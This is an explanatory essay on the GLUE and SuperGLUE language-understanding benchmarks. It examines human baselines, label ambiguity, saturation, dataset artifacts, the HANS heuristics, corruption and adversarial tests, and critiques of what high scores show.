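On 24 May 2019, the best system on the leaderboard was a BERT model trained jointly on several tasks, which scored 83.9. About six weeks later, XLNet had reached 88.4. The SuperGLUE paper reported that this was 1.3 points above the human average, although XLNet beat people on only four of the nine tasks.

People stayed ahead of models longest on RTE and the WNLI puzzles. In mid-2019 the best models scored 86.3 on RTE, 7.3 points below the human score of 93.6, and trailed people by 5.5 points on WNLI. Wang and colleagues expected both gaps to be hard to close. SuperGLUE uses the same RTE data, and by 2023 the best system on its leaderboard scored 96.0 on that task, above the human score.

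### Predicting labels and understanding sentences

A GLUE score measures how often an answer matches the official label. A model can therefore beat people by learning how a dataset's annotators tended to label examples. QQP is the clearest case. Nangia and Bowman could not find a concise set of instructions that matched QQP's labels, so their workers had to guess how similar two questions must be to count as equivalent. BERT could learn the threshold from 363,846 examples.

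To see how much the extra data mattered, Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on smaller training sets. With 1,000 examples per task, it scored below people, who had seen only 20, on both QQP and MRPC. On QQP, it reached 77.8 accuracy and 55.8 F1, behind people on both measures. With 5,000 QQP examples, it was slightly ahead.

Expertise also affects human scores. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, whereas five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on a 200-sentence sample in an earlier study by Warstadt and colleagues. This is one reason Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative.

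The unanimous examples in the table, on which all five workers agreed, were a check for unclear instructions. On these examples, people overtook BERT on MRPC, and BERT's lead on QQP shrank from about 11 points to less than 4. Nangia and Bowman concluded that vague guidelines had lowered the human scores on these two tasks. The check somewhat favors people because it keeps the examples on which they were most certain, and selecting the examples on which BERT was most confident would likewise have raised BERT's score. But BERT also scored higher on the unanimous examples for most tasks, which suggests that many of the discarded examples were badly labelled or hard for everyone.

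Some official labels are doubtful. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) give an RTE example labeled as entailment, with the premise "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament" and the hypothesis "Women are poorly represented in parliament." A careful reader could object that the hypothesis is not limited to the Pacific. In MultiRC, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, they found a question with the proposed answers "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass." The dataset marks one true and the other false, so anyone who judges them the same way gets one wrong.

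### When people disagree

Other examples have no single right label because competent readers interpret them differently. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about inference often persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context raters saw, which carelessness would not explain.

When readers disagree about a label, a model can outscore people even if it understands the sentences no better. Suppose that 60% of readers would call a certain pair entailment and 40% would call it neutral. The majority of a panel of five random readers would then choose entailment 68% of the time. If one panel sets the official label and another takes the test, they agree only 57% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the official label 68% of the time.

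If a fifth of a test set consists of such pairs and everyone agrees on the rest, the second panel scores 91.3% and the model scores 93.7%. The model leads by more than two points because its estimate of what most readers would say is steadier than the panel's. These numbers are invented, but both MNLI's labels and the human score did come from votes among five people.

Five votes are also too few to show how divided people are. A three-to-two vote might come from a pair that splits readers 60 to 40, or from one on which nearly everyone would agree. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) therefore introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per example. For each of its SNLI and MNLI examples, only three of the original five labels agreed. If the true share for one label is 60%, an estimate from five people has a standard error of 22 percentage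 points, compared with 5 for an estimate from 100 people.

With that much data, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, the ideal output would be 0.6 and 0.4, but a model gets the same accuracy score whether it gives the majority label a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the uncertainty of inference models at the time did not resemble human disagreement, and argued for testing models on the full range of plausible judgments.

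### SuperGLUE, the harder replacement

Once models had passed the human average, GLUE could measure little further progress, so Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019. It has eight main tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE, RTE and the Winograd puzzles. RTE is unchanged, but the puzzles are in the marked-pronoun format (WSC) that RoBERTa's developers also used.

The other six tasks came from about 30 proposals that researchers submitted after a public call. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models could not yet do but most college-educated English speakers could, so they measured both BERT and human performance on the candidates. They also allowed longer texts, such as paragraphs and news articles. For CB, one of the inference tasks, they used only texts on which annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time, which removes some of the ambiguity that affects MNLI.

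The table's last column gives the best result on each task among the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues compared in 2023. These results come from different systems.

| Task | Question for the model | Training examples | People | Best system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | What is the answer to a yes/no question about a passage? | 9,427 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Does the text imply that one of its clauses is true? | 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
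| COPA | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect of another? | 400 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which proposed answers about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news story? | 101,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two contexts? | 6,000 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
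| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 554 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Models soon passed people on SuperGLUE too. By 2023, four years after its release, people ranked eighth on its leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. They still had the top scores on the SuperGLUE tasks COPA, WiC and WSC.

### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Declerck and colleagues argue that such rankings do not justify claims of superhuman performance, because the conditions for people and models were so different. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 test examples, which for BoolQ is 3% of the test set. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the baselines that SuperGLUE's creators collected themselves. The rate is unknown for MultiRC, on which people made errors 18.2% of the time. People's scores came from a majority vote on most tasks, but on WiC they were the average of individual scores,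 which is usually lower.

These objections differ in strength. A random sample of 100 examples makes a human score less precise, by about three points in either direction for BoolQ, but does not bias it downward. Low pay and thin instructions do lower the score, as do wrong labels that a model can learn to reproduce. Majority voting raises it, since five people voting usually do better than one person. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that people are still better than the systems either.

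The human scores are still useful as a cautious estimate of what people can do after a few minutes of practice. A large deficit, such as BERT's 23.5 points on RTE in 2019, is therefore good evidence that a model is weak at a task. Scoring two points above people is much weaker evidence that a model is good at it.

### Scores in 2026

The table compares the human scores with those of recent encoders. EdgeCoder is the small English model from the ModernELECTRA paper by Shtopko and colleagues. The Ettin scores come from Weller and colleagues, and the UltraBERT scores from Park and colleagues. For people, the table uses accuracy on MRPC and QQP, Pearson correlation on STS-B, and the matched set for MNLI. These choices raise the human average by about a point compared with GLUE's own scoring. The table omits WNLI.

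| Task | People | EdgeCoder (31M weights) | Ettin (68M) | Ettin (150M) | UltraBERT (152M) | UltraBERT (380M) | Ettin (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
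| MNLI | 92.0 | 84.5 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 |

The comparison with people is rough because the human scores come from test examples, while the encoders' scores come from development sets that researchers also used for tuning. Papers also report different metrics for MRPC and STS-B.

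An Ettin model with only 68 million weights has a higher average score than people, although it trails them by 5 points on MNLI and almost 10 on RTE. The largest Ettin model leads people by 4.7 points on average. More than two thirds of that lead comes from MRPC and QQP, where the workers had trouble with the labels, and most of the rest comes from CoLA. People are still ahead on SST-2, MNLI and RTE, but by less than a point, which is too small a gap to tell whether they or the model are better.

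An encoder can also pass people on CoLA because its pretraining happens to resemble the test. Some encoders, including ModernELECTRA's, learn in pretraining to detect which words in a text another network has replaced, which is close to judging whether a sentence is acceptable. When Park and colleagues gave one of their encoders a short extra round of this training, its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other GLUE tasks rose by only 0.5.

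GLUE scores improve less and less as encoders get bigger. In the Ettin family, going from 17 million to 68 million weights adds 8 points to the average, while going from 400 million to 1 billion adds 0.8. The largest model had only a third as much pretraining text, so this may understate the benefit of size. More pretraining text doesn't help indefinitely either. Park and colleagues pretrained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion word pieces and found that GLUE scores stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion, even though the encoders kept getting better at predicting hidden words.

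### Is GLUE saturated?

Passing people does not in itself make a benchmark useless, since models may still differ from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score anyone has reached. They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

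saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five are within the margin of error and close to 0 when they are well separated. Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the test set private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets.

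The same formula can be applied to RTE. The five best development scores among the encoders that Park and colleagues and Weller and colleagues list range from 91.3 to 93.9. To stop very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a set of n examples had √n. For RTE's 277 examples, this gives a saturation of 0.92, which is very high, while using the full 277 gives 0.25, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues used full test-set sizes in their own study, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands. The count of 29 is therefore less certain than the general pattern.

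### Who still uses GLUE

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have little reason to report GLUE scores. GLUE tasks need only a label or a number, whereas these models generate text, and developers now test them on reasoning, coding and long documents. People also don't usually fine-tune these models for each task, so the models, like the crowdworkers, have to guess each dataset's labelling conventions. Declerck and colleagues cite results from 2023 in which ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored 85.2 on RTE, well below the fine-tuned systems. Today's models are far stronger, but a low score without fine-tuning would still be hard to interpret.

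Many companies and researchers use small encoders to classify or search large amounts of text cheaply, and these models' GLUE scores still differ by several points. Weller and colleagues report that the smaller BERT had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face in March 2025 alone. They also found that an encoder with 400 million weights beat a text-generating model with 1 billion on MNLI, 91.3 to 89.9, after training both on the same data. Researchers have built versions of GLUE for other languages, including Bulgarian, Sinhala and Luxembourgish (*LTZGLUE*; Plum, Körner and colleagues, 2026).

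GLUE also suits papers on fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. These papers compare several ways of training the same model, so whether that model has outscored people matters little, as long as the methods' scores differ by more than chance. The tasks also take little compute, and many published results are available for comparison.

GLUE measures only some of what matters in choosing an encoder, though. Shtopko and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeBERTaV3, which has a GLUE average of 88.1, scored 20.2 on a set of search tasks, about half the score of the much older BERT. Park and colleagues found a similar conflict within a single design. Hiding 50% of the text in pretraining instead of 6% lowered the GLUE average from 89.5 to 87.5 but raised the search score from 43.5 to 45.0.

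## Does a high GLUE score show that a model understands language?

A high GLUE score shows that a model is good at predicting the labels in GLUE's datasets. To conclude that the model understands English, one has to accept three further claims:

1. A model can't predict the labels well without understanding the sentences.
2. The test examples are a fair sample of the skill that each task is meant to test.
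3. The tasks together are a fair sample of what people do with language.

All three are doubtful, though most of the evidence concerns MNLI. MNLI matters for other tasks too, because many researchers start fine-tuning on those tasks from an MNLI checkpoint.

What counts as understanding is open to dispute. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum condition for inference tasks, which is that the answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. They did not try to say what would be sufficient.

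### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Much of MNLI fails that condition. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each hypothesis without showing it the premise. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network. The table compares the two classifiers' accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label.

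| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The classifiers relied on a *dataset artifact*, an unintended pattern that lets a model predict the label without the skill the task is meant to test. This one comes from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "no," "never" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses, which might or might not be true, by adding a reason or purpose, so "because" is a sign of a neutral hypothesis. For entailment, they replaced details with vaguer words such as "some" or "various."

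The instructions may have encouraged these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed hypothesis for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset. But no single word reveals many answers, so the classifier's accuracy comes from many weak cues. In MNLI, for example, "because" occurs in only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses.

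Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models they tested scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy matched examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap doesn't prove this, because some cues appear in examples that would be easy without them. For example, it is easy to infer that a dog is an animal without using the word "animal" as a cue to the label.

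BERT depends less on these cues than the models of early 2018 did. On the mismatched sets, the best of those models scored 76.5% overall and 64.4% on the hard examples, a gap of 12 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that the smaller BERT scored 84.9% overall and 76.7% on the hard examples, a gap of 8 points.

The presence of a cue in the data also doesn't show that a particular model uses it. To test this, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) had one language model propose surface cues that might predict MNLI's labels. Another rewrote examples to remove a cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences. If a classifier's probability for the associated label then fell, the classifier had been using the cue. BERT used nine of the ten cues tested this way, and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa wasn't affected by cues for contradiction that affected BERT, although both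 had been trained on the same examples.

The other inference tasks are less vulnerable to this shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each of several datasets. It scored 54.3% on MNLI but 47.7% on RTE, slightly below chance. RTE has few training examples, so a stronger classifier might still find a cue. Poliak and colleagues found no usable cue in DPR, a set of pronoun puzzles converted to inference examples in the same way as WNLI.

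### Removing words and changing their order

Another way to test whether a task requires understanding is to corrupt its sentences and measure how much accuracy remains. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) removed classes of words from GLUE's datasets and found that scores stayed high on most tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment in 2026.

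The table shows their results for the smaller RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on intact sentences and then tested on damaged ones. The measures are Matthews correlation for CoLA, F1 for MRPC, accuracy for RTE and Pearson correlation for STS-B.

| Task | Intact | Words shuffled | Without nouns | Without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 58.8 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| MRPC | 88.1 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
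| RTE | 70.8 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 67.6 |
| STS-B | 89.9 | 85.2 | 55.8 | 85.3 |

Shuffling the words removes almost all of the model's score on CoLA, as it should on a test of grammar. On STS-B, shuffling lowers the score by less than five points, so a high score is little evidence that the model can tell "a dog carrying a man" from "a man carrying a dog." MRPC scores stay high without nouns and after shuffling, but they are no better than the F1 of about 81 that a program gets by calling every pair equivalent.

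On MNLI, the same model scored 87.8% on intact examples and 72.8% without nouns. Earlier work had found that people could not label many of these damaged examples. To compare models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis computed the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

For RoBERTa on MNLI this is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%. On RTE it is only 19%.

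They ran the same test on eight large language models without fine-tuning them. Those models might do well on damaged MNLI examples because they saw the originals in pretraining, or because the cues survive the damage. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built 368 new examples, most based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most premises, other language models wrote hypotheses that either imitated MNLI or followed instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels.

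Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, and so without words such as "not" and "never," all seven models tested this way kept more on the cue-free examples. The examples did not exist when the models were trained, so the models can't have memorised them, and the cues are the better explanation. The exact figures are less certain, because a single volunteer labelled most of the examples and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

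On intact cue-free examples, every model scored between 93% and 98%. The models can evidently draw the inference without a cue, even though they also use cues. MNLI can't separate inference from cue use because both lead to the same answer on so many of its examples.

### HANS: sentences that share their words

Hypothesis-only classifiers miss any shortcut that involves comparing the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI assume entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They built a test set called HANS around three versions of this rule:

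- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. The rule wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced."
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. The rule wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

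Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these rules. The training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could treat those as a special case and keep the rule for everything else.

HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates, 10,000 for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its examples. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment."

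| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in every cell. BERT got none of the examples right that only swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators." It did better on some others, including 39% of those with two nouns joined by "and," so it did not always follow the rules.

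HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three people with linguistics training averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the rules that caused BERT's errors don't explain theirs.

McCoy and colleagues attribute most of BERT's failure to MNLI rather than to the network's design. Other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that distinction. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

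Some of this improvement came from memorising templates. In one experiment, the added data included passive sentences labelled "not entailment" but none labelled "entailment," and BERT learned a new shortcut that made it get every entailed passive wrong. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) found better signs of general learning. Its most successful additions only swapped subjects and objects, but they also raised accuracy from 41% to 89% on one kind of sentence with a prepositional phrase.

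### Do larger encoders avoid the shortcut?

One objection to HANS is that it exposed a weakness of only one small model from 2018. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned encoders of different sizes on MNLI, using both a standard training program and their own, and tested them on HANS. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS.

| Encoder | Weights | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
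|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| Smaller BERT | 110 million | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| Larger BERT | 340 million | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 125 million | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

The reply is largely right. Bigger and better-pretrained encoders score much higher on HANS, and the larger RoBERTa gets four in five examples right without special training data.

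But the MNLI score doesn't reliably show which models have improved. BERT-medium reaches 80% on MNLI while scoring near chance on HANS. The smaller BERT's HANS score differs by 15 points between the two programs, but its MNLI score differs by only 0.3. Longer fine-tuning helps smaller encoders on HANS, apparently because MNLI's few counterexamples take longer to learn. These counterexamples are too few to affect the MNLI score much.

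Making models larger may also be of limited help. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3, both fine-tuned on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS. Small encoders still have the old weakness, and the baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples.

Training methods designed to discourage shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on some examples. *Learning from others' mistakes* trained BERT to pay less attention to examples that a much weaker model could already solve. Accuracy rose from 18% to 54% on HANS examples where the constituent rule is wrong, but fell from 99% to 86% where the rule is right, and the MNLI score fell by almost four points. Part of the improvement on HANS therefore came from answering "entailment" less often, rather than from recognising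 when that answer is correct.

### Does RTE inherit MNLI's shortcuts?

If an encoder learns these rules from MNLI, a model that starts RTE fine-tuning from its weights might keep them. Fine-tuning on RTE takes a few hundred small updates, compared with tens of thousands on MNLI, so it may not be enough to undo the rules. I have not found a study that tests this directly.

The indirect evidence suggests that hypothesis cues explain little of the gain. MNLI initialization raised BERT's RTE accuracy by ten points or more, and negation words can't have contributed much of that if RTE's hypotheses barely predict its labels. Word overlap is a more plausible explanation. In the RTE example about weapons in Iraq, the hypothesis is the premise without "No" and "Yet," and the right label is "not entailment." MNLI's most common exception to the overlap rule, a negation in the premise only, would help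 with that pair but not with one that reverses who did what to whom.

A researcher could test this by fine-tuning the same encoder on RTE from pretrained weights and from an MNLI checkpoint, then evaluating both models on HANS, which uses the same two labels as RTE. If the MNLI start raised RTE accuracy but lowered accuracy on the HANS examples where the rules are wrong, part of the gain would come from a shortcut. MNLI could also help on both RTE and HANS, since a model trained on RTE's 2,490 examples alone may rely on word overlap even more.

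### GLUE's own diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues expected that an average score would hide weaknesses of this kind, so they included a hand-written diagnostic set in GLUE. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited them to make pairs whose sentences differ in one small but important way. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, which gave 1,100 examples.

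One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but the first follows from the second, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. The sentences share nearly all their words, so word overlap doesn't help a model choose the label. Classifiers that read only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

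Each example in the diagnostic set has tags for what it tests, such as double negation, the scope of "all" or world knowledge. The set has no training data, so researchers run a model's MNLI classifier on the examples and upload the predictions with those for the nine tasks.

The labels are unbalanced (42% entailment, 35% neutral, 23% contradiction), so GLUE scores the set with R₃, an extension of the Matthews correlation to three labels. If a model gets c of n examples right, gives label k to pₖ examples, and the true number with that label is tₖ, then

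R₃ = (c × n − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(n² − Σ pₖ²)(n² − Σ tₖ²)]

Suppose that 100 examples have labels in the true proportions, 42 "entailment," 35 "neutral" and 23 "contradiction," and that a model answers "entailment" for 50, "neutral" for 30 and "contradiction" for 20. If 54 of its answers are right, R₃ = (5,400 − 3,610) / √(6,200 × 6,482) = 0.28. If 87 are right, with the same proportions of answers, R₃ is 0.80. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 42% accuracy and an R₃ of 0.

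Those two values match the actual results. The best original baseline scored 0.28, and six language researchers who each labelled the same sample of 100 examples averaged 0.80. The researchers were specialists, so their average is not comparable with the crowdworkers' scores on the main tasks.

The jointly trained baseline with attention and ELMo had the best GLUE score but scored only 0.22 on the diagnostic set. Its separately trained counterpart, which had a stronger MNLI classifier, had the best diagnostic score, 0.28.

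Wang and colleagues also found a mistake that resembles the HANS rules. Deleting a detail usually leaves a sentence true, so "I saw a small bird" entails "I saw a bird." Negation reverses the direction, so "I didn't see a bird" entails "I didn't see a small bird." Several baselines detected the missing word but predicted entailment in the wrong direction.

In 2019, the SuperGLUE paper reported that models had reached 0.42 on the diagnostic set, about half the human score of 0.80. At about the same time, models were passing the human average on the main tasks. A few hundred carefully chosen examples can therefore make models look much weaker, but they do not show how often models make such mistakes in practice. Wang and colleagues selected the examples for their difficulty and warned that scores on them should not be expected to reflect performance in applications.

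### Tougher versions of the same tasks

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) changed GLUE test examples on a larger scale. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including MNLI and RTE. The attacks introduce typing errors, replace words with near-synonyms or add distracting text, to change a model's answer without changing the correct one. All the models tested did much worse than on the original examples. People had to check the results, because about 90% of the examples that the automatic methods produced either changed the meaning or misled human readers too.

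*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests models fine-tuned on a GLUE task on unaltered sentences from a different dataset for the same task. For example, a model trained to judge sentiment is tested on reviews of another kind. Accuracy again fell for every model. Some of that drop may reflect differences in labelling conventions rather than a lack of skill, since two groups of annotators rarely apply labels in exactly the same way.

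For MNLI, there is also *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI. Over three rounds, its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa did little better than a version given only the hypotheses.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report results for recent models. The language models in the table answered a plain question about each pair, with no fine-tuning. The RoBERTa row combines results from the smaller version, fine-tuned on MNLI or RTE, and a larger one trained on several inference datasets, including ANLI.

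| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

Grok 4.7, which reasons at length before it answers, has the lowest MNLI score in the table and the highest ANLI score. It was tested on only 400 examples per task, but the difference from RoBERTa is far too large to be due to chance. Its MNLI score is plausibly low because it was not fine-tuned to match how MNLI's annotators separate neutral from contradiction. Ranking a fine-tuned encoder against a general model by MNLI score can therefore give the wrong order.

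ANLI is also a biased test. Its annotators kept looking for examples that the models of 2019 got wrong, so it was bound to be hard for RoBERTa. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that, when following instructions, recent general models that seem fully reliable on standard prompts often fail on paraphrased, reordered or noisy versions.

### What GLUE leaves out

GLUE would cover only part of what people do with language even if its labels and test examples were perfect. No GLUE task requires a model to follow an argument through a long document, take part in a conversation, write anything, or handle a language other than English. MNLI includes excerpts from transcribed telephone calls, but the model only judges how each excerpt relates to a second sentence.

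Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, arranged in arbitrary rooms. They argue that researchers treated GLUE, and ImageNet in computer vision, in a similar way, using a limited set of data to measure general ability although nobody had derived that set from an account of what general ability consists of. In their view, adding more tasks would not help, because no dataset can be general, and researchers should test specific skills for specific purposes.

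GLUE's task selection supports part of this criticism. Wang and colleagues began by observing that human understanding is "general, flexible, and robust," but they chose existing datasets because the field already considered them challenging. That is a reasonable way to find hard tasks, but it doesn't establish that the tasks represent language use.

Bowman, one of GLUE's designers, accepted that such benchmarks had serious flaws. In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) set out four requirements for a good benchmark. A high score should imply that a model does the task robustly, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test set should be large enough to detect real differences, and the benchmark should discourage harmful social biases. They judged that most benchmarks of the time fell short.

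Bowman and Dahl also warned against replacing ordinary test sets with adversarial ones. Collecting examples that a current model gets wrong guarantees low scores, but the test set may no longer represent the skill it was meant to measure. Bowman and Dahl preferred to improve how ordinary test data is collected. Raji and colleagues doubt that a general benchmark can be valid at all, so better data would not answer their objection. Both positions imply that we can conclude little from a model outscoring people on GLUE until someone has shown what GLUE measures. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that saturation shows a task is solved only if the benchmark was valid.

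The best defence of GLUE is that it was mainly a tool for comparing methods. Its designers wanted to know which training methods would transfer knowledge between tasks or texts, and a benchmark can rank methods usefully without measuring understanding. Experiments by Bhargava and colleagues give this defence some support. Encoders with higher MNLI scores generally did better on HANS too, so the pretraining that raised GLUE scores also reduced reliance on a shortcut that GLUE doesn't test for.

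The defence is weaker for small differences between methods. When Bhargava and colleagues changed only the training program, the smaller BERT became far better at rejecting false inferences, but its MNLI score stayed almost the same. A researcher who compared the two programs on GLUE alone would have judged them equal.
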